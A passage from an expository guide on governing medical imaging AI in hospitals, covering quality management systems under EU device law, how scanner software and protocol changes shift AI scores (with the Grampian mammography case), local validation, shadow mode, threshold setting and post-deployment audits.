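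The Utrecht project shows that a large teaching hospital can assign these duties before a tool enters routine use, but it does not show that the quality system prevented errors or that the monitor helped babies. In 2022 the hospital was still developing the system, and the tool was ready only for studies of its clinical effect.

### Mayo Clinic and Duke: more control as the model nears patients

A research team that doesn't expect its model to reach patients has little reason to keep a medical device file. If the model turns out to be useful, the team may have to redo much of the work. Overgaard, Graham and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing quality management systems to close the AI translation gap*, propose that hospitals add controls in stages. Their article, from Mayo Clinic and Duke University, does not report on a particular tool.

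In early research, the team is free to experiment. When it decides to turn the model into a product, it starts to plan development formally, manage risks and keep design records. The plans, risk management and records cover the whole product, including the software that connects the model to the clinic. People outside the team review or audit the work. At deployment, the hospital adds standard procedures for monitoring and changes, and a way to keep working if it has to switch the tool off. Overgaard and colleagues recommend similar discipline for software that is not currently regulated, because the rules or the software's purpose may change.

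The proposal requires support from the hospital's leadership, an inventory of its algorithms, and training for researchers who have never worked under design controls. It sensibly avoids burdening projects that will never leave the laboratory, but some records are hard to recreate later. If the ventricle team forgets which children's scans it used for training, it cannot prove that its test set is independent. The first stage should therefore include a record of where the data came from, who labelled them and how the team divided them into training and test sets. Overgaard and colleagues report no measurements of time saved or errors avoided.

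### Amsterdam: testing a device QMS on software

OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, already had a quality management system based on ISO 13485 for the surgical instruments and 3D-printed guides it made. *Applying and validating a quality management system for in-house developed medical software* (Lagerburg, van den Boorn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same system would work for a prediction model in the hospital's electronic patient record.

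A data scientist, two doctors, a technical physician and two medical physicists built the model. The doctors decided which data were clinically relevant and what sensitivity and specificity the model needed. One medical physicist and the technical physician made sure the project followed the QMS. They compared the 32 components of the QMS with the documents the data scientists already produced under CRISP-DM, a general six-step method for data projects.

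Six components, such as packaging and sterilisation, clearly did not apply to software, and the team later dropped four more. For the remaining components, documentation was sufficient in 32% of cases, incomplete in 23% and missing in 45%. The data scientists already had a test protocol and a validation report. They had no risk analysis, market search or user training material, probably because a data project can succeed without them.

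An external expert judged the technical file a good basis but questioned the validation because the team had not used IEC 62304. Lagerburg and colleagues reply that ISO 13485 already contains all the elements of IEC 62304. However, IEC 62304 has specific requirements that ISO 13485 lacks, such as checking the known faults of third-party software components.

The team also argues that a frozen model needs validation only before use and after changes. They wrote a post-market plan but considered regular post-market reports unnecessary for this model. This is the weakest part of the account, because the team overlooks drift. Article 5(5) also requires the hospital to review experience from clinical use.

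Despite these weaknesses, the study is useful evidence that a hospital can adapt its existing quality system for medical devices to software. Lagerburg and colleagues conclude that this takes little extra effort if developers already work in a structured way, but they do not report hours or costs. Much of the infrastructure came from the supplier of the patient record system, so a hospital that builds everything itself should expect more work.

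### Choosing a system

A hospital can seek full ISO 13485 certification, use a reduced version of that standard without a certificate, or base its system on ISO 15189, the standard for medical laboratories. The Amsterdam system is close to the reduced version, and Utrecht followed the laboratory standard. The published accounts give no prices, so the table's cost entries are estimates of relative expense.

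| | Full ISO 13485 certification | Reduced system | Laboratory-style system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Permanent quality manager and trained internal auditors | Part-time work by a mixed team, with one person in charge of the file | Central AI team with data scientists and quality staff |
| Cost | Highest, with audit fees as well as staff | Lowest, mostly staff time | Moderate if laboratory quality staff can help, otherwise high |
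| Audit burden | Usually an outside audit every year, plus internal audits | Internal audits and occasional outside review | Internal audits; the laboratory's own accreditation would not normally cover AI software |
| Suitability for AI | Good for design control and complaints; needs IEC 62304 and a plan for drift | The same gaps, plus anything the hospital wrongly leaves out | Good for clearance, training and routine checks; needs IEC 62304 and design controls |

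Certification makes most sense for a hospital that plans to sell its software or form a company. A reduced quality system is enough for one or two low-risk models if the hospital also follows IEC 62304 and adopts repeated clearance and competence checks from laboratory practice. A central team becomes worthwhile when several departments run their own models, because each department would otherwise need its own data scientist and quality lead.

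Small hospitals may not be able to do any of these. Bartels and colleagues suggest regional AI laboratories that would develop, buy and check software for them, as regional medical laboratories already do for blood tests. Under the current Article 5(5), a regional laboratory that is a separate legal entity could not simply pass its own software to those hospitals.

### Do these systems stifle local research?

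One of the strongest criticisms of EU device law is that it could stifle innovation and threaten niche devices for small groups of patients, according to *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The ventricle model is the kind of project at risk. Few children need it, no company has an obvious reason to make it, and a doctor with a working prototype may give up after seeing the paperwork.

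Bartels and colleagues acknowledge that a full QMS takes time and money and may appear to hamper innovation. They reply that hospitals already accept such controls for laboratory tests, and that a good system should speed up implementation by settling responsibilities early. The legal burden is also lighter for early research, because MDCG does not treat products used only for research as in-house devices. A team can therefore train and test the ventricle model on old scans without an Article 5(5) file, although data protection and ethics rules still apply.

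The reply is persuasive on safety but less so on speed, because none of the three accounts compares projects with and without a QMS. A hospital can reduce the burden by matching the paperwork to the risk. It should not ask a software team to write a 3D-printing procedure, and it should provide templates and someone who knows how to fill them in.

### A minimum for one small model

OpenRegulatory's *In house devices under the MDR*, a vendor's guide, matches the QMS condition to separate procedures for risk management, management, clinical data, manufacturing, traceability, improvement and communication. A hospital with one small model can put all of these in a single short manual. The ventricle model would then need eight documents:

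| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| Quality manual | Who can approve, change or stop a model; how staff report problems; who answers the authority |
| Purpose and market search | Children with shunts, head CT only; products considered and why they are unsuitable; repeated every year |
| Risk file | Each hazard, its safeguard and evidence that the safeguard works |
| Technical file | Requirements, data, design, software components, Annex I checklist, and test results against limits set in advance |
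| Instructions and training record | How to correct an outline, when not to use the model, and who has had training |
| Version log | Date, reason, test result and approval for every release |
| Monitoring record | Corrections, failed scans, incidents and action taken |
| Public declaration | MDCG's template, completed and published on the hospital's website |

The main hazard is that the software outlines only part of an enlarged ventricle, making a blocked shunt look harmless. As a safeguard, the software shows the outline on the scan, and the radiologist must accept or redraw it before the volume enters the report.

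The hospital can also monitor how often radiologists correct the model's outlines, with little extra work. Suppose the model analyses 50 scans a quarter and radiologists redrew 10% of outlines during validation. Five corrections a quarter would be normal. Ten or more would occur by chance only about once in 41 quarters, so a count that high should prompt a review. A quarter with no corrections would be rarer still and might mean that radiologists had stopped checking. But with so few scans, the hospital could miss a real decline for months. If the correction rate doubled to 20%, the count would have only a 56% chance of reaching ten in the first quarter.

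Four roles are enough to run the quality system. A neuroradiologist is the clinical owner, who sets the acceptable error and approves each release. The data scientist who built the model maintains it, and a deputy from IT or medical physics can take over. A quality lead keeps the file and can block a release. One person could be both deputy and quality lead, but the data scientist should not approve their own work.

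The deputy matters most when the developer leaves. In Utrecht, the software engineer who helped build the sleep monitor stayed involved to update it, and the intensive care unit did not acquire that expertise. This arrangement works only while the engineer or an equally skilled colleague is available. For the ventricle model, the hospital should make a department responsible for maintenance, budget for the hours, and keep the code, data and passwords in accounts that the hospital controls.

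Before the model goes live, and once a year afterwards, the deputy should rebuild it from the archive without the developer's help and reproduce the recorded test results. When the developer resigns, the clinical owner and quality lead confirm that the deputy can take over, then appoint a new deputy. If nobody can maintain the model by the developer's last day, the hospital switches it off and radiologists go back to assessing the ventricles without it.

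## What scanner and protocol changes do to imaging AI

A scanner or protocol change that makes scans slightly noisier or sharper can alter a neural network's score, because the network processes each scan as a grid of numbers. A radiologist can usually still read these scans and may hardly notice the difference.

### Why the same patient produces different numbers

Radiation dose mainly affects noise, the random speckle that comes from counting a limited number of X-ray photons. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so halving the dose raises noise by about 41% but leaves the average brightness of the tissue roughly the same.

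Slice thickness matters most for small or thin objects, such as a thin layer of blood, which looks fainter in a 5 mm slice. Thicker slices also contain less noise, so they can look cleaner to a radiologist even though these objects are harder for the software to detect.

A CT scanner measures X-rays from many angles, then calculates the slices using a filter called the reconstruction kernel. A sharp kernel brings out fine edges but amplifies noise, and a soft kernel suppresses both. The table shows a simplified example, a row of five pixels with a small bright spot in the middle. Neural networks contain many small filters that compare neighbouring pixels. The network filter here doubles the middle value and subtracts the values on either side.

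| Image | Pixel values | Filter's response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30, 30, 60, 30, 30 | 60 |
| Smoothed | 30, 37.5, 45, 37.5, 30 | 15 |
| Sharpened | 30, 15, 90, 15, 30 | 150 |

The same spot in the patient produces responses that vary tenfold. This sharpening would also roughly double the random noise in healthy tissue, so healthy scans could score higher too.

Contrast processing also affects imaging AI. A digital mammography machine first makes an unprocessed image, then adjusts its contrast, edges and brightness for human readers. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies usually design their products for processed images because hospitals rarely keep unprocessed ones for long. In MRI, brightness has no fixed unit, so new software or a new scanning sequence can rescale brightness across the whole image.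 Developers often standardise brightness before the network analyses the scan, but this does not undo changes in sharpness or in the contrast between tissues.

A scanner manufacturer's software update can change several aspects of imaging at once. One update to Hologic mammography machines raised the dose for small breasts and added a new option for displaying the breast's edge. Mackenzie and colleagues examined the image headers of 498 UK mammography systems and found seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. The dose settings on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. The audit did not measure AI scores, so it does not show how often these differences affect an AI tool.

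### What a shift in scores does to the error rates

Suppose the tool's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for healthy patients and 2.5 for patients with the disease. The tool flags every score above 1.2. This threshold is 1.2 standard deviations above the healthy mean, so the tool flags 11.5% of healthy patients. It is 1.3 standard deviations below the diseased mean, so sensitivity is 90%.

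If a software update adds 0.7 to every score, the threshold is only 0.5 above the healthy mean and 2.0 below the diseased mean. The table shows this case and two others.

| Change | Healthy patients flagged | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 90% | 0.96 |
| Every score rises by 0.7 | 31% | 98% | 0.96 |
| Every score falls by 0.7 | 3% | 73% | 0.96 |
| Only diseased patients' scores fall, by 1.0 | 11.5% | 62% | 0.86 |

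The AUC stays at 0.96 when both distributions move together, so someone who checked only the AUC would miss the fault. In a screening programme with eight cancers per 1,000 women, the upward shift would make the software flag 314 women per 1,000 instead of 121 and find fewer than one extra cancer. Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.9 would restore the original results exactly.

A downward shift is more dangerous because fewer flags can look like an improvement. The last row shows a change that removes visible signs of disease, as thicker slices might. In the same screening programme, flags would fall only from 121 to 119 per 1,000, so the change would be almost impossible to detect from the flag rate. Moving the threshold would not fix this either, because restoring 90% sensitivity would mean flagging about 42% of healthy patients.

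### The Grampian study

The best-documented real example comes from NHS Grampian in north-east Scotland. In a study published in 2023, researchers ran Mia, a commercial breast-screening product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored mammograms from 55,916 screens between April 2016 and March 2019. The images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. The AI did not affect anyone's care, because human readers had already decided whom to recall for further tests.

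Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the manufacturer's preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of them, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service had recalled.

The researchers then gave Kheiron data from 16,204 screens to calculate a local threshold, which was 0.2938. At this threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, at a different time on each, although nobody had changed the AI. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the mammography machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, did not get the upgrade during the study.

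| Measure | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| AI's monthly recall rate at the 0.2938 threshold | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrade caused the jumps. A change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time, and the human reader's recall rate would probably have changed too.

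Kheiron then set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. Few cancers dated from after the upgrade, so the researchers had to supply 35 more to make the second threshold reliable. On the 45,444 screens not used for calibration, the two thresholds gave a recall rate of 13.0% and a sensitivity of 91.4% (277 of 303 cancers found at screening). Mia would have recalled 16,033 fewer women on these screens than with the preset threshold, but missed 21 more cancers. The first human reader found 261 of the cancers and recalled 5.4% of the women, less than half the recalibrated AI's rate.

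The study covers one product at one centre and does not identify which image change in the upgrade caused the problem. Two of its authors worked for Kheiron, but academic researchers calculated the results in a computing environment that the company could not access.

Later accounts have changed the details. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a live deployment in which the upgrade tripled the recall rate to nearly 50%, but this combines two separate results. The 47.7% was the recall rate at the preset threshold over the whole period, when about 82% of the screens came from machines still running the old software. The threefold rise occurred at the first local threshold. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a fourfold rise and name a different software version.

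### What Grampian did next

Between February and October 2023, the screening centre used a newer version of Mia on live cases. Staff paused changes to the mammography machines during that period, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). A pause of several months is manageable for a study, but a permanent one would block repairs and security fixes.

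The machines were by then running software version 1.10. The manufacturer advised recalibrating the AI before the study began, but the team didn't have time to do this and get it approved, so they used thresholds derived from the earlier data. Mia's recall rate was 14.6% among the 10,889 women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the increase could be natural variation or an effect of the newer machine software. The AI version had also changed, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

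The centre limited the harm from false alarms by having people check the AI's results. Two people read every mammogram as usual, and senior readers then reviewed the 1,345 women whom only the AI had flagged for recall. They recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer, and 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. A service that recalled women on the AI's result alone would not have had this safeguard.

A larger UK trial, with a planned start in autumn 2025, will test several AI products on 660,000 women, according to the University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?*

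### Other products and other machines

Google's mammography AI also flagged more women for recall when they were imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the machine model used in Grampian. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI on stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. The AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model. The two models were used on different women, so the machine may not explain the whole gap.

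The team then ran the system in shadow mode at 12 London sites. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the stored images, but the AI recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, aiming to bring the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The first service met this target, with 6.7% for the AI and 4.7% for the reader, but the second missed it, with 10% and 4.7%.

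The original thresholds came from images about eight years older. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to newer machines, a change in how readers made decisions and a different mix of cases, so acquisition shift is only part of the explanation.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), a Swiss study, tested the commercial product ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from three machine models. It compared one threshold for all machines with a separate threshold for each, and found that changing the threshold could not fully correct the differences in performance between machines.

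| Machine | Flagged, shared threshold | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Flagged, own threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 8.4% | 77.1% |

At the shared threshold, the AI missed a third of the cancers on the Philips machine, but a manager who saw only the flag rates might have thought it worked best there. Lowering the threshold raised sensitivity, but it was still well below the 94.3% that two human readers had achieved on the same images. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may need to stop using an AI tool on a particular machine, even though this product was licensed for all three machines.

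The Philips figures are based on only 35 cancers. The study also set and tested the thresholds on the same data, which tends to make them look better than they are. It compared different women on different machines, so it cannot show what would happen if one clinic changed its equipment.

Some studies have found that performance differs little between scanner manufacturers. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) tested Mia on 275,900 cases. Across the three English centres, one using Hologic machines, one GE and one Siemens, specificity ranged only from 89.2% to 89.9% and sensitivity from 76.9% to 79.9%. Kheiron, which developed Mia, was involved in the study, but an outside research organisation carried out the main statistical analysis. Kelly and colleagues also found broadly consistent results for Google's system across the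 same three manufacturers.

In Grampian, Mia's specificity at the preset threshold was only 52.7%. The most likely explanation is that Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model but had not previously evaluated it on Hologic's Selenia Dimensions. A hospital should therefore ask whether the supplier has tested the product on the hospital's exact scanner model and software version, since a general assurance that it works with the manufacturer's scanners is not enough.

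### Evidence from CT and ultrasound

Soliman (2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*) altered 21 public chest CT scans by computer and ran a freely available nodule detector on each version. The scans contained 126 lung nodules that at least three radiologists had marked.

| Version of the scans | Nodules found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 45.2% |
| Simulated dose reduction, two levels | 52 and 53 | 41.3% and 42.1% |
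| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

The fall with 5 mm slices appeared at every detection threshold tested, so it resembles the last row of the score-shift table more than a simple shift. This makes physical sense because a thick slice blends a small nodule with the surrounding lung.

But the test included only 21 patients, so its results are imprecise. Even if the 126 nodules were independent, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on the original scans would run from 37% to 54%. Many nodules came from the same patient, so the true uncertainty is larger. The small differences between the original, low-dose and 3 mm versions could easily be chance. Soliman also simulated lower dose by adding random noise to finished images, which does not fully reproduce a real low-dose scan. The detector was trained on a benchmark drawn from the same public collection, which should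 have helped it, so a sensitivity of only 45% on unaltered scans raises doubts about the set-up. The test supports checking slice thickness before use, but hospitals should not apply its percentages to a commercial product.

Results can also differ between models that receive the same images. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examined an update to ultrasound software that measures the stiffness of breast masses. Some models still performed well after the update and others did not, so a hospital with several AI tools should test each one separately.

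### Preparing for a planned change

The steps below combine advice from the Royal College of Radiologists and from Mackenzie and colleagues with lessons from the screening studies. The time limits are suggestions.

1. At least four weeks ahead, the imaging engineers tell the person responsible for the AI tool what will change. They supply the release notes and say whether they can reverse the change. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that release notes are not always complete and that hospitals cannot always undo an update.
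2. The hospital asks the AI manufacturer in writing whether it has tested the new configuration and which threshold applies.
3. Staff collect scans for comparison and book time for approvals. In Grampian's live study, the lack of time for recalibration and approval left the team with old thresholds.
4. If there are several scanners, the engineers change one first.
5. The tool goes into shadow mode for that scanner. Radiologists prioritise its scans as they did before they had the tool, and staff know that a missing alert means nothing.
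6. A radiologist and a medical physicist check the threshold. They then approve the tool, agree a new threshold with the manufacturer or leave the tool switched off for that scanner.
7. Someone records the decision and the new configuration.

The amount of testing should depend on the size of the change. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as a major change that needs full revalidation, while an upgrade within the same model may need only a limited comparison. This is a sensible starting point for radiology, but the Grampian upgrade was also within one model, so even a limited comparison should include the AI's flag rate.

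The best comparison uses the same patients before and after the change. Whether this is possible depends on what will change:

| Change | Same patients both ways? | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| CT kernel or slice thickness | Yes, if the scanner still holds the raw data | Reconstruct each scan with the old and new settings |
| Mammography processing | Yes, if the clinic has kept unprocessed images | Process each image both ways |
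| Dose | Not without exposing patients to extra radiation | Shadow mode, with simulated noise as an early warning |
| New scanner model | Not normally | Shadow mode and a full local accuracy check |

Staff may need to start saving data before a scanner or protocol change, because CT scanners often delete raw data within days or weeks. The NHS breast screening programme does not routinely store unprocessed images because of the cost, according to *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*. Staff can also scan a phantom, a test object that imitates the body, but image processing may treat it differently from real tissue.

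In an invented example, a hospital plans to use a sharper kernel for head CT. Staff reconstruct 300 recent scans with both the old and new kernels and run the bleed-detection tool on each version. The tool flags 40 scans with the old kernel and 66 with the new one. It flags 38 scans with both kernels, two only with the old and 28 only with the new. A radiologist reviews the 30 scans on which the results differ and finds one bleed, among the 28. With the new kernel, the tool therefore finds one more bleed and raises a net 25 more false alarms. Both versions come from the same scans, so a change in case mix cannot explain the difference.

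The hospital could ask the manufacturer about raising the threshold until the new kernel also produces 40 flags. But matching the flag rate does not prove that the tool still finds the bleeds, so staff should also compare each confirmed bleed's scores under the old and new kernels. If bleeds score lower with the new kernel while healthy scans score the same, a new threshold will not solve the problem. About 30 of the 300 scans would show a bleed, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, so the hospital should save the raw data from as many confirmed bleeds as it can during the notice period.

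### When there are no matched scans

Without matched scans, a hospital can still compare the overall distribution of scores before and after the change. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* uses this comparison to convert new scores to the old scale, separately for each scanner. If 90% of patients used to score below 0.30 and 90% now score below 0.45, the method turns a new score of 0.45 into 0.30. It does the same across the whole range, so the hospital can keep the old threshold.

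The method works without diagnoses, and 250 new cases were enough in the mammography tests, whereas the Grampian calibration used thousands of screens, many with known outcomes. A simulated software update that made mammograms sharper upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity, and the method quickly restored it. The research team included Kheiron staff and used its own test model, so the results do not show that the method would work on a commercial product.

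It cannot help if the AI has become worse at separating healthy from diseased patients, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. It also changes how a regulated device behaves, so a hospital should use it to investigate a shift and leave any correction to the manufacturer.

### Recording results by software version

For every scan, the hospital should be able to find the scanner, its software version, the kernel or processing setting, the slice thickness, the dose setting, the AI version and the threshold. Most of the imaging details are in the DICOM header. The header has a standard field for the scanner's software version, but Mackenzie and colleagues found that each mammography manufacturer stores its processing settings in a different field, often as a string of codes without a key. Headers can also be incomplete or wrong, so staff should check a sample of them against the scanner.

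The hospital should report flag rates separately for each scanner and software version. If five equally busy scanners each have a flag rate of 10% and one scanner's rate rises to 30%, the hospital-wide rate rises only to 14%, which could pass for ordinary variation. The hospital can plot each separate rate on a control chart, which shows when the rate has moved further than chance would explain.

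An automatic alert for any previously unseen scanner software version would also catch unannounced upgrades. The tool could then run in shadow mode for that scanner until someone had checked it.

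## Measuring accuracy on local patients, before and after go-live

A manufacturer's accuracy figures come from other hospitals' patients and scanners, so a hospital needs its own. Before go-live, it can first test the software on stored scans, then run it in shadow mode, and finally decide on the threshold. The results become the baseline for later audits, which repeat the same measurements to see what has changed.

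### Choosing the reference standard first

The hospital should first decide what will count as the right answer, because this choice can change the measured sensitivity more than any fault in the tool. Kelly and colleagues measured the sensitivity of Google's mammography AI in two ways on stored images. The AI flagged 91% of the cancers that screening had found at the time. When they also counted cancers found during the following 39 months, its sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader.

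Both figures are correct, but a hospital that used the longer follow-up for its baseline and the shorter one for its next audit would record a false improvement. The written definition should therefore state the length of follow-up and specify how to classify common borderline cases. For the head-CT tool, it might include any bleed that appears in the final report or on a repeat scan within seven days, and exclude old blood.

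### Testing on stored scans

Staff collect consecutive scans from every scanner that will feed the tool. A hand-picked set tends to leave out the blurred, incomplete and unusual scans that cause trouble later. The scans should also be recent, since the London evaluation of Google's AI started with thresholds based on images about eight years old.

The number of diseased patients determines how precisely the hospital can measure sensitivity. If the head-CT tool's sensitivity is about 90%, 100 bleeds give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and 200 give about 4. At 100 bleeds per 1,000 scans, the hospital would need 2,000 scans to reach 200 bleeds. For a rarer disease, it can add older confirmed cases. It should then calculate the flag rate and PPV from the consecutive scans alone, because the added cases would inflate both.

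If the supplier uses local scans to set the threshold, the hospital should test the tool on a separate set. It should also count the scans that the tool rejects, which would otherwise be missing from the results.

### What shadow mode adds

A tool can pass a test on stored scans and still perform poorly on live ones. The breast-screening unit at Derby and Burton, one of 14 UK sites in a service evaluation, used more than 23,000 past cases to calibrate and test a commercial AI product. It then ran the product silently on 9,547 live cases between December 2023 and March 2024. The AI would have recalled 13.6% of the women, compared with the 3.2% recalled by two human readers.

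Three of the unit's radiologists, Shama Puri, Mark Bagnall and Gabriella Erdelyi, published the results in *Clinical Radiology* in March 2025. According to AuntMinnieEurope, staff reviewed 1,135 cases that only the AI had flagged. They recalled one woman, who did not have cancer. The AI also missed eight of the 91 cancers found during the evaluation, and the radiologists judged it unsafe for clinical use. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* suggests that the recall rate was high because the product had not learned to compare a mammogram with earlier ones, as radiologists do.

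The comparison is somewhat biased against the AI. The 3.2% is the rate after the readers discussed doubtful cases, and the unit's usual rate before discussion is 5–5.5%. The AI's sensitivity was 91% (95% confidence interval 84% to 95%), but the known cancers were ones that people had found, so the human readers could not do worse than the AI on this measure. Some women whom only the AI flagged may yet develop cancer; Google's AI flagged a quarter of the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. The workload objection still holds, because the unit would have had to review about 119 extra women per 1,000.

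Shadow mode also shows whether scans reach the tool. In Grampian's live study, an IT error kept the images of 4,992 women (29%) from the AI because the software ended a session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The AI's exclusion rules removed another 1,260 women. De Vries and colleagues compared the women affected by the IT error with the others and found almost the same cancer rate, 10.2 and 10.3 per 1,000, so the loss probably did not distort the results. A hospital can catch this kind of fault within days by comparing the number of eligible scans in its archive with the number of AI results.

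A hospital can measure the flag rate, the failure rate and the time to a result within a few weeks. At the first London service, data from 1,358 women were enough to measure the AI's recall rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. Sensitivity takes much longer to measure. The two London services together found only 73 cancers in about two months. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes eight months of silent running in South Birmingham, during which the human readers' recalls led to 78 cancer diagnoses. For a rare disease, most of the evidence on sensitivity therefore has to come from stored scans.

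### Deciding on the threshold

The hospital should write its acceptance rule before it sees the shadow results. The London team reset its thresholds because the AI exceeded the target recall rate. It also required the predicted number of arbitration cases (those needing a further opinion because readers disagree) to stay below 2.5 times the usual level.

Staff capacity can also determine the choice of threshold. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes a clinic where people reviewed AI-flagged cases again after normal double reading. The AI flagged 10.6% and 11.2% of cases in two pilots. This was more than the clinic could review, so the team switched to a stricter threshold before going live, and the AI then flagged 7.4%.

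Before accepting a stricter threshold, staff should have a clinician review every confirmed case that would fall below it. They should then test the new threshold on scans they did not use to choose it.

The person responsible for the tool can approve it, agree a different threshold with the manufacturer, extend the shadow period or refuse the tool. Refusal has to be a real option, and staff will find it hard to act on a result like Derby and Burton's if the hospital has already paid and announced a launch date.

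### The repeat audit

The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example protocol for AI that looks for pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung, on chest X-rays. The department carries out the audit once in shadow mode and repeats it after go-live:

1. Collect the AI result and the radiologist's report for every chest X-ray in the period.
2. Search the reports for pneumothorax, leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax".
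3. Match each AI result to its report.
4. Have an expert radiologist review every disagreement and decide who was right.
5. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and predictive values.

The table shows an invented audit of 2,000 X-rays in shadow mode.

| AI result | Report | X-rays | Expert's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | 42 | Not reviewed; counted as 42 pneumothoraces |
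| Pneumothorax | None | 33 | 5 pneumothoraces, 28 false alarms |
| None | Pneumothorax | 10 | 8 pneumothoraces, 2 errors in the report |
| None | None | 1,915 | Not reviewed; counted as none |

There are 55 confirmed pneumothoraces. The AI found 47 of them, a sensitivity of 85%, and the radiologists reported 50, or 91%. The College also defines an *enhanced detection rate*, which is the number of cases that the report missed and the AI caught, divided by all confirmed cases. Here it is 5/55, or 9%.

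The expert review matters because the protocol's basic definitions assume the report is correct. Without the review, the five extra pneumothoraces would count as false alarms and the two reporting errors as misses, and the AI's sensitivity would appear to be 42/52, or 81%.

Nobody reviews the X-rays in the bottom row, so the audit misses any pneumothorax that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked. Reviewing a random sample gives only weak reassurance. If an expert checked 200 of the 1,915 X-rays and found no missed cases, the true miss rate among them could still be about 1.5%, which would mean 29 missed cases and a sensitivity of only 56%. Checking patients who had a chest CT or returned to hospital within a few days is usually more productive.

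The enhanced detection rate is useful only in shadow mode, because radiologists who see the AI's result will include its correct findings in their reports. The College suggests comparing how often radiologists and emergency doctors detect a pneumothorax before and after go-live. For emergency doctors, the auditor uses notes written before the radiology report was available.

### Why flagged cases alone cannot give sensitivity

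Departments that cannot search their reports by computer can use the College's simpler audit, in which someone reviews only the X-rays that the AI flagged. In the example, 47 of the 75 flags are correct, so the PPV is 63%. This audit cannot measure sensitivity, which also depends on the pneumothoraces the AI missed, because those are all among the X-rays it did not flag. The AI in the example missed eight, so its sensitivity is 85%. If it had missed 80, its sensitivity would be 37%, but the audit would give the same result.

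A very large study can have the same limitation. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) examined a commercial bleeding detector on 332,809 head CT scans from 37 US radiology practices. The detector flagged 13,569 of them. Radiologists reviewed 200 scans to establish the right answers. All 200 came from the flagged group, according to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Such a sample can show how many flags were right, but not how many bleeds the detector missed in the 319,240 scans it didn't flag.

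### When radiologists have seen the AI result

Once a tool is live, the radiologist's report is no longer an independent check on it. A radiologist who trusts the head-CT tool may look less carefully at scans it doesn't flag, and so fail to report more of the bleeds the tool missed. The audit then doesn't count those bleeds as misses.

The figures below are for an invented example of 100 patients with a bleed. In this example, radiologists report every bleed the tool flags. They also report nine of the ten bleeds it misses in shadow mode, but only half of those it misses in live use.

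| Situation | Flagged by the tool | Missed by the tool but reported | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 90 | 9 of 10 | 90/99 = 91% |
| Live, same accuracy | 90 | 5 of 10 | 90/95 = 95% |
| Live, after drift | 80 | 10 of 20 | 80/90 = 89% |

In the second row, the tool seems to have improved because radiologists are missing more bleeds. In the third, its true sensitivity has fallen by ten percentage points since the shadow period, but the audit shows a fall of only two.

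Flanders and colleagues call this problem incorporation bias and acknowledge it in their own audit, where radiologists could see the AI result as they dictated. The best remedy is a reference that does not depend on the report, such as pathology or the patient's later course. If none is available, a second radiologist can reread a random sample without seeing the AI result or the first report. The sample should include many unflagged scans, because these contain the findings that both the AI and the first radiologist missed.

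### Using language models to read the reports

Sorting thousands of reports by hand takes too long for most departments. Older automated methods mislabelled up to 10% of reports, according to *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* (2025). Large language models handle varied wording better, but their published error rates differ widely.

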